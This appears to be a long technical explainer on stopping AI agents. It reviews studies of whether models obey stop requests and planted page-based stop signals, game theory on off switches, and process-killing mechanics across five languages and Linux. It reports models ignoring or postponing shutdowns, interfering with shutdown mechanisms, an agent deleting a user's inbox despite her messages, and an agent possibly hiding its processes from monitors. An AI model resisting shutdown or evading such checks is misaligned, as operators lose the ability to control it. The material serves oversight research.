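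Undecidability is a bigger problem for cooperative stops. No general checker can determine whether an arbitrary handler will return, let alone whether the agent will have stopped by then, which is one reason a callback needs a time limit. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theoretical study of agents that use tools, finds a similar division. A monitor can enforce a suitable rule once someone has written it as an automaton, a machine that moves between defined states. But in a sufficiently expressive rule language, no algorithm can always tell whether a rule forbids anything. The rule "no steps after the order" is simple enough to avoid this problem.

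### What would count as evidence?

According to Schneider, a monitor must have enough control over its target to stop it from taking further steps, and the target must be unable to interfere with the monitor. It is reasonable to apply the same conditions to evidence that an agent has stopped. That evidence should be an observation made after the order to stop, by a component that controls the agent's processes and that the agent can't alter.

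Control matters because a process can be alive without showing any sign of it. A server that has gone quiet on the network may be dead or just unreachable. The kernel can better determine whether a process has ended, since no process on the machine runs without it. Its confirmation that the harness, the shell and the test runner have all ended meets the standard for those three processes, but a final line in the harness's log that reads "shutting down" doesn't, even if it is accurate.

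In *Safe AI Evaluation*, Lu (2026) proposes an independent verifier for test runs of AI agents, with its criteria and records protected from both the agents and the software that carries out the operation being checked. Something other than the kill switch should therefore confirm that the agent has stopped. The verifier can be simple, because checking whether a process is still running is much easier than working out what a capable agent was trying to do. When the stop is urgent, Lu recommends stopping the agent first and checking afterwards.

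Under this standard, the operator has to trust the component that makes the observation. An agent with administrator rights may be able to replace the program that lists processes with one that leaves out its own. Observing from below the operating system, for example from the hypervisor that runs the virtual machine, avoids this problem, but then the hypervisor has to be sound. Every check relies on some component in this way, so none provides final proof. In practice, the operator has to choose a component that the agent cannot reach.

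The observation also covers only what the component controls. *The Law of Stop* (2026) lists at least six places where someone could halt an agentic system: the model, the interfaces to its tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the computing hardware and the power supply. A halt at one of them doesn't stop the whole system. For example, an agent that loses access to one tool may switch to another.

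*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, refines Schneider's theory by separating the actions a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe. The server's kernel can prevent the coding agent's harness from starting another process. But once the harness has pushed code to the code host, the kernel can't prevent the host from publishing it, and may not be able to observe the publication either.

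Even a correct observation can quickly go out of date. Lu gives the example of a program that starts a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. Killing the agent cuts off the signal and triggers the task, so a process list taken immediately after the kill could be accurate but not show the task that is about to start. Lu proposes disabling the task before stopping the agent. This requires a record of everything the agent has started or scheduled, kept where the agent can't access it.

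## Do AI agents obey when they are told to stop?

An operator can also try to stop an agent by telling the model to stop in plain words. This stop is cooperative in two ways, because the harness has to put the message into the model's next prompt and the model then has to comply.

A stop message may not reach the model in time, or the model may disregard it, and it is hard to tell from outside which happened. Summer Yue, whose agent deleted her inbox, had told it to "confirm before acting". A screenshot posted by Willison (2026) shows the agent issuing deletion commands while she typed messages to it, and the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that hundreds of emails were lost. Her messages may have waited behind work already under way, or the model may have read them and carried on. A better harness would fix the delay but would not make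 the model obey.

### Noticing a request without acting on it

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes an experiment that separates the two faults. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, were given the harmless job of logging in to a server, checking its disk, memory, load and busiest processes, and writing a summary. After the first or second command, a message told the agent to halt and issue no further commands. The message came at the end of a command's output in 20 runs and as part of the conversation in another 20.

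None of the agents stopped in any of the 40 runs. After the instruction to stop, they ran about 2.5 more commands on average, which was roughly the rest of the job. They mentioned the instruction in all 20 final reports when it came through the conversation, so in those runs they had noticed it and finished the job anyway. They never mentioned it in their final reports when it came in the command output.

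Both models are old, and the result doesn't hold for every model. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of runs with the same set-up. Timing also seems to matter. GPT-4o-mini never stopped mid-task, but it turned back every time a login notice told automated agents to keep out.

Agents also have trouble with ordinary changes of plan. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six models on web tasks in which the user adds to, revises or retracts the request partway through, and found that even capable agents often continued with outdated assumptions.

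### How often current models comply

The best recent figures come from *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), which cut recorded agent sessions off at a chosen point, added a stop request and recorded the model's response. It tested seven models on 150 tasks or sessions, with six wordings of the request and ten stopping points for each, making 63,000 tests in total. The model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator.

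On average, models failed to comply with requests to stop in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified (bugs in real software projects), 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line jobs) and 1.4% on SWE-chat (recorded sessions with developers). The rates varied widely. Qwen 3.8 27B failed in 11.7% of Terminal-Bench tests, and in 18.2% of SWE-chat tests when the request was simply to please stop now.

Some models continued even after confirming the signature. Kimi K3 verified one scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted". In another test, it received a token budget warning with an instruction to stop and treated the warning as a reason to hurry.

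Biyani and colleagues also ran the two benchmarks without any way to verify the request. In a further test, they planted unauthorised stop requests in files and query results that the agent read while working. The correct response to these was to carry on.

| Model | Did not comply, signature check available | Did not comply, no check | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
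| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

All the figures are for Terminal-Bench. Without a signature check, the models that stop most readily for their operator tend to stop for a stranger too, so anyone who can give them text to read can interrupt their work. The check probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the first two columns, because the instructions that came with it also listed stopping as an available action, which may have helped by itself.

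An operator can't rely on a refusal to reveal that a model isn't stopping. In 77% of the non-compliant responses across both benchmarks without the check, the model continued the task without refusing or asking for a delay.

The tests record only how a model responds to the request to stop. On the two benchmarks, the researchers didn't run the commands the model proposed, so a model that would have stopped after one more command counts the same as one that would have continued for another hour.

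### KILLBENCH and other people's agents

The person who needs to stop an agent isn't always its operator. A website owner may find someone else's agent harvesting personal data from the site but have no access to the model or its harness. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2025) presents KILLBENCH, a benchmark that tests whether text on the page can stop such an agent. The researchers have since revised the benchmark to cover newer models.

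They distinguish two kinds of kill switch. An internal one changes the agent itself, for example its weights (the numbers that training sets) or its standing instructions, and needs privileged access. An external one works only through what the agent takes in, such as web pages and tool outputs. It is external because the text comes from outside the agent, but the model still has to read that text and comply, so this is a cooperative stop, unlike a firewall or a forced kill.

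The harmful half of the benchmark has 550 requests in eight categories, including cybercrime, harassment, misinformation and the collection of personal data. Each uses one of ten known ways of disguising a harmful request. Lee and colleagues tried these requests on four kinds of agent: an ordinary text agent, one with standing instructions to ignore stop signals on web pages, one that also sees images of the pages, and one built on a model with its safety training removed.

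The stop signal was always on the second page the agent visited. There were four versions:

- a handwritten command made to look like a system message;
- AutoGuard, a text found by automated search that argues the agent has no authorisation;
- a legal notice citing computer-misuse laws;
- a string of near-gibberish that the researchers had optimised on another model to trigger refusals.

An agent counted as halted if it issued a final action such as "stop", or if it refused and took no further step toward the task, even when the harness retried up to three times. The main score is the percentage of runs in which the agent halted immediately after the signal, excluding runs in which it had already refused. With the handwritten command, GPT-5.2 halted at the signal in 72.4% of runs and refused before seeing it in 25.1%, so its score is 72.4 / (100 − 25.1), or about 97%.

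In the table, the first number is the score for the ordinary text agent and the second is for the agent instructed to ignore stop signals.

| Model | Handwritten command | AutoGuard | Legal notice | Optimised string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% / 20% | 83% / 19% | 73% / 18% | 11% / 7% |
| Grok-4.3 | 89% / 6% | 74% / 32% | 28% / 4% | 5% / 3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 45% / 4% | 48% / 13% | 14% / 5% | 2% / 2% |
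| Gemma4-31B | 20% / 0% | 22% / 1% | 3% / 1% | 1% / 1% |

AutoGuard got the highest score in the benchmark, 98%, against the image-reading agent on Grok-4.3. The model without safety training still halted in 36% of runs with the handwritten command and 39% with AutoGuard, but it almost always ignored the legal notice.

The drop from the first number to the second is the most important result for anyone facing a malicious agent, because the agent's owner writes the standing instructions and can easily add a line about ignoring stop signals. Some of the remaining halts may be refusals that would have happened without the signal. When GPT-5.2 had such instructions and met AutoGuard, only about 20% of its halts cited the text on the page as the reason.

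The signals also stop harmless agents. On 250 legitimate tasks, GPT-5.2 completed 79% without a signal, 22% with AutoGuard, 2% with the legal notice and 1% with the handwritten command. A site that put the handwritten command on every page would stop nearly all of its visitors' assistants along with the malicious agents.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. The scores are upper bounds because every agent that reached the second page received the signal, whereas a real agent might skip that page or truncate the text. They ran each combination only once to save money, and used only one model for the test with harmless tasks. The benchmark covers only web agents and measures whether an agent halted, not whether the harm occurred.

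### Interfering with a shutdown

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that, in tests, some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism when it would keep them from finishing an assigned task. Telling the models to allow the shutdown cut the rate of interference to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for OpenAI's o3. Grok 4 stayed at 72% until the instruction took priority over all others, which brought its rate down to 2%. *The Law of Stop* notes that resistance became more common when the researchers moved the instruction from the user's message into the system prompt, where developers put standing rules.

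Thorstad warns against reading too much into this. The main study used one task with nothing harmful at stake, and most of its thirteen models showed little sign of the behaviour. In follow-up work on three leading models, explaining how to comply removed it entirely.

### Why would an agent leave its off switch alone?

Lee and colleagues present KILLBENCH as a test of corrigibility, an agent's disposition to accept correction. In the original definition, which Thorstad summarises, a corrigible agent tolerates attempts to change it or turn it off, doesn't deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and, as it develops, preserves the programmers' ability to shut it down.

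*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent would have a reason to behave this way. In the game, a robot aims to do what is best for a human but may be unsure what that is. It can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose the action is worth either +1 or −1 to the human, and the robot considers both equally likely. Being off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0 on average, the same as switching off. If the robot waits, a human who knows the action's value allows it when it is good and blocks it when it is bad. Waiting is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 on average, so the robot gains by not disabling the off switch.

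A robot that is certain an action is worth 1 expects 1 from acting and at most 1 from waiting for the human's decision, so it gains nothing by waiting. If the human wrongly blocks one good action in ten, waiting is worth only 0.9, and the robot does better by disabling the switch.

The same example shows how much human error a less certain robot would accept. Let $p$ be the robot's probability that the action is good, and $e$ the chance that the human decides wrongly. Waiting is worth $p(1-e)-(1-p)e = p-e$, and acting is worth $p-(1-p)=2p-1$. For a robot that leans toward acting, waiting is better only if $e < 1-p$, meaning that the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot thinks the action is to be bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool.

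The result also depends on the robot treating the human's choice as information about what is good. If it treats the switch as a random event, it gains nothing by waiting for the human to decide. Today's language models don't explicitly calculate any of this, so the game describes an incentive and can't predict how often they will comply. Still, a model that postpones a shutdown because its fix is ready to submit resembles the robot that is certain it knows what is good.

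Being stopped can also change what an agent learns to do. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. If we ignore the walk outside, carrying is then worth 0.5 on average, less than sorting. The robot learns to stay indoors, although nobody wanted to discourage it from carrying boxes. In other settings, it could learn to disable the stop button.

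A learning agent is safely interruptible if interruptions don't teach it to avoid or seek them. Formally, its behaviour must approach what would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Q-learning is safely interruptible because it estimates an action's value using the best next action available, even when the operator forces a different one. Sarsa needs a small change to become safely interruptible, because it uses the next action that actually occurs, including a forced one. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) adds that policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly toward higher reward, also aren't safely interruptible by default.

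In this theory the interruption is forced, so the agent has no request to obey. The proof requires the button to fail sometimes during learning, because constant interruptions could keep the agent from exploring. The chance that the button works approaches 100% only over time. That is acceptable in training but not for an emergency switch, which has to work the first time.

### What a compliance rate can tell an operator

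A compliance rate helps an operator estimate how often a stop request will be enough, but not predict which agents won't comply. If 1,000 agents running on Qwen 3.8 27B received a stop message and behaved as that model did on Terminal-Bench, about 117 would not comply. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, about 11 would not.

A model that obeys every stop request in testing may still fail to obey one later. Without the signature check, Grok 4.6 complied in all 300 SWE-bench tests. By a common rule of thumb, zero failures in 300 independent trials are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1%, and these trials weren't fully independent because they came from only 50 tasks. On Terminal-Bench, the same model failed in 7.3% of tests. An emergency may differ from both benchmarks much more than they differ from each other, especially if someone has tampered with the agent's instructions.

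Munirathinam also tested code in the harness that ended the loop when the halt message appeared, which took the decision away from the model. This stopped all 120 runs across six models, whereas asking the models to stop had worked in 23% of runs on the same task. This is expected, because the code ends the loop regardless of what the model writes. But like a registered handler, it works only if the harness is still running properly.

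## What can each programming language stop by force, and what can it only ask to stop?

If one part of a harness is stuck, a stop check elsewhere in the same program, like the one Munirathinam added, may never run. The language's runtime, which manages a program's threads and memory while it runs, mostly determines what the rest of the program can do about the stuck part.

Python, JavaScript, .NET, Go and Rust, which broadly match the five kits in Microsoft's toolkit, rely mainly on cooperative stops. None of them has a safe, general way to kill a thread that shares memory with the rest of the program.

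### Why languages gave up on killing threads

Suppose two threads of the harness share a list of open tasks and a list of finished ones. A lock, which only one thread can hold at a time, protects both lists. One thread takes the lock and removes a task from the open list. Someone kills the thread before it adds the task to the finished list. What should happen to the lock?

If a thread is killed while holding a lock, the lock can stay closed, and every other thread that needs the data it protects then waits forever. The Windows function TerminateThread can kill a thread this way, and Microsoft's documentation advises against using it in all but the most extreme cases. If the killed thread held the lock that protects the process's memory allocation, the other threads freeze the next time they try to allocate memory.

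Suppose a thread is forced to stop while it holds a lock and is moving a task from one list to another. If the runtime releases the lock, the other threads carry on with a task that is on neither list. Java's `Thread.stop` released locks this way. Java's developers declared it unsafe in 1998, and since Java 20 calling it has only raised an error.

The runtime has no better option than these two, because only the thread's own code contains the steps needed to finish the move. Python has never offered a way to force a thread to stop. According to the Python documentation's *threading* page, the module is loosely based on Java's threads but supports fewer operations, and Python threads "cannot be destroyed, stopped, suspended, resumed, or interrupted."

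The operating system can force a whole process to end, which avoids most of the problem. The lists, the lock and all the threads disappear together, so no thread is left to read the damaged lists. Damage outside the process can remain, such as a half-written file or a lock shared with another program.

### A tool call that never returns

Say the coding agent has a search tool, which is a function inside the harness. The tool should read a file piece by piece, but because of a bug it never moves on from the first piece:

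```
while position < length:
    search the piece at position
    # the programmer forgot to increase position
```

A call runs a loop that never waits for anything and never checks for a stop request. The harness sets a five-second timeout on the call. What is still running after six seconds?

The search tool never yields, meaning it never hands control back to the runtime. A tool that hangs while waiting for a network reply is easier to stop, because waiting code usually does yield, and the runtime can then deliver a cancellation.

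### Python

A Python harness can use `asyncio`, the standard library's system for running many jobs that spend most of their time waiting. Its event loop runs one job, called a task, until the task reaches an `await`, and then runs another. When the program calls a task's `cancel()` method, the loop raises an error inside the task on its next cycle. The task can clean up and end, or catch the error and carry on. The Python documentation's *Coroutines and Tasks* page discourages catching the error to carry on, but says that `cancel()` doesn't guarantee cancellation.

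The stuck search keeps the event loop from reaching its next cycle. If the harness starts the search with `wait_for(search(), timeout=5)`, the timer doesn't go off after 5 seconds, because it runs on the same loop. At second 6 the search is still running, and the harness can't read a message from the user or call a kill handler that runs on that loop.

Even a task that does yield can exceed its limit. `wait_for` cancels the task when time runs out, then waits for it to end. With a five-second limit, a task that spends 20 seconds cleaning up would run for 25 seconds.

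Python 3.15, the October 2026 release, lets a program end a group of tasks early by calling `TaskGroup.cancel`, according to the Python documentation's *What's new in Python 3.15* page. Programmers previously had to add a task that raised an error on purpose. The new method still can't stop a task that never yields control.

The harness could instead run the search in a separate thread, using `asyncio.to_thread`. The timer then works, so the harness gets a timeout error at second 5 and moves on, but the search keeps running in its thread. If the tool also changed files, it could still be changing them after the harness had told the model that the call timed out.

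Python's `join` is easy to mistake for a way to kill a thread. In *How kill a Thread?*, a post on Python's discussion forum, a programmer started a thread that slept for ten seconds, called `join(5)` on it and then printed "Thread is killed." Five seconds later the thread printed "Thread is done." The call had only stopped waiting for the thread. `join` returns the same value whether the thread ended or the time ran out, so the caller has to use `is_alive()` to check whether the thread is still running.

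The surviving thread can also keep the harness from exiting, because Python normally waits for all threads to finish before exiting. A programmer can avoid the wait by marking the thread as a "daemon". Python then stops the thread abruptly, but only when the whole program exits. The Python documentation warns that this may leave files or database transactions open.

Python has one fairly strong way to interrupt running code. On Unix-like systems, a program can set an alarm signal to arrive in five seconds and register a handler that raises an error when it does. The Python documentation's *signal* page uses this to stop waiting for a serial device to open when the device may be switched off. If the stuck search is ordinary Python code in the main thread, the error breaks it out of its loop at second 5.

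This works only under fairly narrow conditions. Python runs signal handlers in the main thread, so if the search is in another thread, the error interrupts the main thread instead. The signal only sets a flag, and Python calls the handler when it reaches its next instruction. A long calculation inside a library written in C may delay that for an arbitrarily long time. A loop that catches every error and tries again would also catch this one and keep running.

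The error can also arrive at a bad time. In the Python documentation's example, it arrives just after the program has taken a lock and before the code that would release it takes effect, so the lock stays held, as it would if someone had killed the thread. The documentation therefore advises complex programs not to raise errors from signal handlers. Python's C interface has a function that raises an error in a chosen thread, but it has much the same weaknesses and can't interrupt a calculation in C either.

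A child process is much easier to stop. With Python's `subprocess` module, the harness can run the search as a separate program. If `run()` is given a time limit, it kills the child when time runs out, waits for it to end, and only then reports the timeout (Åstrand, *subprocess*). At second 6 the search has stopped, even if it was stuck in C code.

Another function in the same module, `communicate()`, also accepts a time limit but doesn't kill the child process when time runs out. The caller has to kill the child and then call `communicate()` again to wait for it to exit. The example in the documentation does this, and a reply to Oren (2024) on a Python mailing list confirmed that the second call is needed. The second call can also hang if the harness killed a shell whose own child still has the output channel open, because the call keeps reading until that child closes the channel.

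The harness can also run Python functions in child processes through the `multiprocessing` module. Its `kill()` method uses SIGKILL on Unix-like systems, while `terminate()` uses SIGTERM, which the child can handle. Python 3.14 added `interrupt()`, which is weaker still because the child can catch and discard the resulting error.

None of these methods ends the child's own children, which the Python documentation's *multiprocessing* page says "will simply become orphaned." In *Daemon 'Grand'-Child Process is not killed*, a programmer's process started a second process that would run for five seconds. The programmer terminated the first process after about a second, but the second still finished and printed its last message. The programmer had marked the second process as a daemon, which Python tries to end when the parent exits. But the parent does this in code it runs when exiting normally,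 and `terminate()` skips that code.

A forced stop can also damage resources that processes share. According to the Python documentation, killing a process while it is using a queue, which passes data between processes, can corrupt the queue for other processes. If the killed process held a shared lock, other processes may wait for that lock forever.

### JavaScript and TypeScript

TypeScript is JavaScript with added type checks, which are gone by the time the program runs, so programs in both languages stop in the same way. Outside a browser, they usually run on Node.js, which also has an event loop.

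In JavaScript, the standard way to ask a tool to stop is an `AbortSignal`. The harness creates one and passes it to the tool. When someone aborts the call, the signal changes state and notifies any code listening for the change. `fetch`, the built-in function for network requests, cancels its request when the signal passed to it is aborted. A search that runs in a loop stops only if the programmer adds a check inside the loop, and the loop also has to pause now and then so that other code can run and abort the signal.

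`AbortSignal.timeout(5000)` should abort the call after 5,000 milliseconds, but it doesn't stop the stuck search, because Node can't process the timer while the search occupies the main thread. As with `asyncio`, the search is still running at second 6, and the rest of the harness's JavaScript is waiting for it.

On Linux, Node normally exits when it receives SIGTERM, even if its JavaScript is stuck. But once a program registers its own SIGTERM handler, Node removes the default behaviour and leaves the exit to the handler, which can't run until the event loop is free. So a developer who adds a handler to save the agent's work before it exits also prevents SIGTERM from stopping a stuck harness, though SIGKILL still works.

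JavaScript in Node can nevertheless force a running loop to stop if the loop runs in a worker, an extra thread with its own event loop. The main thread can call `worker.terminate()`, which stops the worker's JavaScript as soon as possible, even in the middle of an endless loop. If the harness runs the search in a worker and calls `terminate()` at second 5, the search should have stopped by second 6, and the harness keeps running.

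Terminating a worker is safer than killing a thread in Java because workers normally share no objects with the main thread. They send each other copies of their data, so a half-changed list disappears with the worker that was changing it. But if programmers set up shared memory between workers, a terminated worker can leave the shared data half-changed, just as a killed Java thread can.

`terminate()` also depends on the main thread, which can't call it while stuck. Because `terminate()` interrupts only JavaScript, it may not stop a worker that is stuck inside a native add-on, a library written in a language such as C++.

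Node's `vm` module can also force code on the main thread to stop. It can run a script with a time limit and interrupt the script if it runs over, even in an endless loop. That could stop the search at second 5 without a worker, if the harness ran the tool this way from the start. According to Node's documentation, `vm` isn't a security mechanism, so it can't be relied on to contain code that is trying to escape.

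Node's `kill()` sends SIGTERM to a child process unless the caller asks for another signal. On Linux, the call doesn't end the child's own children. In an example from Node's documentation, a shell starts another program, and `kill()` ends the shell but leaves the program running.

The child object also has a misleadingly named property, `killed`, which becomes true when `kill()` successfully sends a signal, whether or not the child has ended. A harness that copied this value into a kill record would repeat the mistake of `terminated = true`. It is better to wait for the child's `exit` event.

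### .NET

In .NET, the harness asks a tool to stop through a `CancellationToken`. It creates a source, sets it to cancel after five seconds and gives the tool a token from that source. The tool is supposed to check the token regularly or register a function for .NET to call on cancellation. Microsoft describes the model as cooperative and lets the receiving code decide how to stop.

The stuck search usually does less damage in .NET than in a Node harness because .NET spreads work over several threads. If the search runs on one thread, the timer fires on another and the token changes state at second 5. The search doesn't check the token, so at second 6 it is still keeping one processor core fully busy, though the harness otherwise works mostly as normal. The harness can use `WaitAsync` to stop waiting for the result, but the search keeps running.

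The older .NET Framework let programmers force a thread to stop with `Thread.Abort`, which raised an error inside that thread and raised it again if the thread's code caught it. The error could occur at any point, including while the thread was halfway through setting up data for the whole program or releasing a file. Microsoft left the feature out of .NET Core, the rewrite that became today's .NET. In current versions, calling `Thread.Abort` only raises an error in the caller, and the compiler warns about the call.

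.NET 7 brought back a similar function, `ControlledExecution.Run`, which runs a piece of code and aborts it when a token is cancelled, even if the code never checks the token. It would probably stop the search by second 6. But Microsoft marks it as unsuitable for production because the abort can corrupt the process. The function also doesn't guarantee that the code will stop. For example, a call into a C library can delay the abort indefinitely.

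For code that won't cooperate, Microsoft advises running it in a separate process and killing that process. In .NET, `Process.Kill(entireProcessTree: true)` ends a process and its descendants. The standard process functions of the other four languages have no equivalent. If the harness had started a shell and the shell had started the test runner, this one call could end both.

The function may still leave some processes running. It skips any process it doesn't have permission to inspect, because it can't determine whether that process belongs to the tree. It finds descendants by following the links from parent to child, so it may miss a process whose parent ended earlier. When the harness then waits for the process to exit, .NET checks only the process at the top. Some descendants may still be shutting down when the wait ends, or may have survived.

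### Go

Go programs divide their work among goroutines, which are like threads but use so few resources that one program can run many thousands. The request to stop travels in a `context`, an object that functions pass to the functions they call. A harness can create a context with a five-second limit. When the time is up, Go closes a channel inside the context, and any goroutine that checks the channel can detect that it should stop.

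The search doesn't check whether it has been cancelled. If the harness started it in a separate goroutine, the harness can return a timeout at second 5 and move on, though the search is still running at second 6. If the harness called the search directly, that part of the harness can't continue until the search returns. According to Go's documentation, a cancel function tells an operation to abandon its work but doesn't wait for the work to stop.

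Go can't kill a goroutine from outside. `runtime.Goexit` ends only the goroutine that calls it. The only sure way to stop the search is to end the whole program, which also ends every other goroutine.

Go has no such function, although its runtime can interrupt the search. Before version 1.14, a tight loop could keep other goroutines off its processor and even stall the whole program when Go needed to clean up memory. Since then, the runtime has been able to force such a loop to pause so that other goroutines can run. Pausing is safe because the goroutine later continues from the same place and can finish its change and release its lock, which a killed goroutine couldn't do.

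For separate programs, Go has `exec.CommandContext`, which ties a command to a context and, by default, kills the command when the context ends. If the harness ran the search as a separate command with the five-second context, the search would have stopped by second 6.

The harness may still hang if it runs the tests through a shell and collects the output in memory. After five seconds, Go kills the shell, but the test runner survives and holds open the pipe that carries the output. Go keeps reading from the pipe until the test runner closes it, which could take twenty minutes or never happen.

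Go 1.20 added a setting called `WaitDelay` for this case. If the developer sets it to one second, Go stops waiting for output one second after the context ends and closes its end of the channel. The harness then gets control back at about second 6. The test runner may die when it next tries to print, because nothing is reading its output, but it keeps running if it prints nothing. The default is zero, which means no limit on the wait.

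So a developer can easily fix the symptom without noticing the leftover process. According to Go's documentation, `Process.Kill` kills only the process itself, not any processes it has started. Killing those too requires the operating system's process groups or control groups.

### Rust

Rust's standard library has no event loop. Most asynchronous Rust programs get one from the Tokio library, so the details here are specific to Tokio.

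An asynchronous job in Rust is called a future, and it makes progress only when Tokio calls it. Each call runs the future until it finishes or reaches an `await` where it has to wait. A program cancels a waiting future by throwing it away, which Rust calls "dropping" it. A dropped future never runs again, so it can't prevent the cancellation the way a Python task can by catching the error it receives. Rust runs only the clean-up code of the objects that the future contained.

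Dropping a Rust future releases the locks it holds. If the future has removed a task from the open list and is waiting at an `await` before adding it to the finished list, dropping it releases the lock and leaves the task on neither list. Rust programmers call code that can survive being dropped at an `await` "cancel-safe," and they have to check for it themselves.

The stuck search never reaches an `await`, so Tokio can't drop it. Wrapping the search in `tokio::time::timeout` with a five-second limit doesn't help, because Tokio checks the clock only between its calls to the future, and the current call never returns. The code that set the limit is still waiting after the five seconds are up. Tokio usually has several threads, so other jobs can continue, but with only one thread the whole harness would hang.

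Tokio can also run slow work with `spawn_blocking`, which puts an ordinary function on a separate thread. The timeout then arrives on time, at second 5. But according to Tokio's documentation, `abort()` has no effect on such a function once it has started. The search continues, and when the harness tries to shut Tokio down, the shutdown waits for the search to finish. A developer can limit that wait, but the search then keeps running until the process ends.

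Rust's `Child::kill()` forces a child process to exit, using SIGKILL on Unix-like systems, but doesn't kill any processes the child has started. Dropping the `Child` object doesn't kill the child either, so a harness that cancels a tool call by dropping its future may leave the tool's process running. Tokio's `kill_on_drop` setting changes this, but it is off by default.

### The five languages compared

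| Language | How code requests a stop | What ignores the request | Strongest stop for one job inside the process | How to kill a child process | Do grandchildren die too? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | `Task.cancel()`, or a flag that a thread checks | A loop without `await`; a task that catches the error; a thread that doesn't check | An error from a signal handler, in the main thread only | `kill()`, or `subprocess.run()` with a time limit | No |
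| JavaScript and TypeScript | `AbortSignal` | Code that doesn't check; any loop that blocks the event loop | `worker.terminate()` for a worker; a `vm` time limit for a script | `kill('SIGKILL')` | No |
| .NET | `CancellationToken` | Code that doesn't check | `ControlledExecution.Run`, which Microsoft advises against in production | `Process.Kill()` | Yes with `entireProcessTree: true`, if .NET can find them |
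| Go | `context` | A goroutine that doesn't check | None | `exec.CommandContext` or `Process.Kill()` | No |
| Rust with Tokio | Dropping a future, or `abort()` | A future that never reaches an `await`; a blocking function that has started | Dropping a future that is waiting; none for running code | `Child::kill()` | No |

The "No" entries describe what the call itself does. A grandchild may still end for another reason, such as trying to write to a channel that no longer has a reader.

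Of the five languages, JavaScript is the best at stopping a runaway loop inside the process, because its workers have separate memory. It is also one of the easiest to freeze completely if the loop is on the main thread. A team would be unwise to choose a language for an agent on this basis alone, because all five can kill a child process that is stuck in a loop, and their differences matter much less when the agent runs in a child process.

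### Run the agent in its own process

The safest arrangement is a separate supervising program that starts the harness as a child process. The supervisor tracks the time and tells the harness to stop. It can give the harness's handler five seconds to save the agent's work, then have the operating system kill the harness if it is still running, and wait for confirmation that it has exited. The stuck search can't block any of these steps, because the supervisor doesn't depend on the harness's event loop.

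The callback time limit in Microsoft's draft specification is also easier to enforce from another process, because a timer there keeps working even if the callback never returns. If a Python kill switch enforced the limit with `wait_for` and the callback looped without an `await`, the switch would hang too and might never record a result. If the callback ran in a thread, the switch would record a timeout, but the callback would keep running.

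The supervisor also has to avoid depending on the harness in other ways. Killing the harness can leave the supervisor waiting for a lock they share, or corrupt a shared queue. Simple messages over a channel are safer if the supervisor puts a time limit on every read and never lets a missing reply delay the kill. The supervisor also shouldn't load the agent's tools or plug-ins into its own process, since one of them could contain an endless loop.

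The harness can apply the same idea to its tools by running each risky one in a child process. If a search gets stuck, the harness can kill it and tell the model that the call failed, without losing the rest of the agent's work. The supervisor is then needed only when the harness itself is stuck.

A separate process takes time to start, needs its own memory, and has to copy data to and from other processes instead of sharing it. For a tool that runs in a few milliseconds, that overhead could exceed the work itself, so a developer might reasonably keep small, well-tested tools inside the harness. But the harness runs for minutes or hours, so starting it as a separate process adds very little to the total running time.

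Most of these languages' own functions can't stop the shell and the test runner, and .NET's can miss some descendant processes. The supervisor therefore has to start the harness in a group that the operating system can end as a whole.

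## How does an operating system stop a process that does not cooperate?

The kernel controls when each program runs on a processor, so it can end a process without running any more of that process's code. On Linux, a supervisor requests this by sending the SIGKILL signal. With a coding agent, the difficulty is ending every process the agent started, which may include a development server left running in the background.

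### SIGTERM and SIGKILL

SIGTERM ends a process by default. According to the Linux man-pages' *signal(7)*, a program can instead run a function of its own, called a handler, ignore the signal, or block it, which delays delivery until the program unblocks it. When a handler returns, the program resumes where the signal interrupted it.

If a process is blocking SIGTERM, sending the signal again has no further effect. Linux keeps at most one pending copy, so the process receives ten blocked signals as one.

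A test runner can ignore SIGTERM even if none of its code deals with signals. A new process inherits its parent's signal settings. When it loads another program, Linux resets signals that had handlers to their defaults, but ignored signals stay ignored. If the harness was ignoring SIGTERM when it started the shell, the shell and the test runner may ignore it too.

A process cannot handle, block or ignore SIGKILL, which ends it, or SIGSTOP, which pauses it. Pausing is less secure because the SIGCONT signal resumes the process, and another of the agent's processes could send that signal.

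According to the Linux manual page *kill(2)*, an ordinary process may signal any process that belongs to the same user. If the supervisor and the agent share a user account, each can kill the other. The agent should therefore have its own account, and the supervisor needs the privilege to signal processes in other accounts.

### When even SIGKILL has to wait

A process stuck inside the Linux kernel is in a state called uninterruptible sleep, which process lists show as "D". *Creating controllable D state (uninterruptible sleep) processes* (Down, 2024) describes a case an administrator might run into, where a new version of a container is ready but the old one won't stop because some of its processes are stuck in this state.

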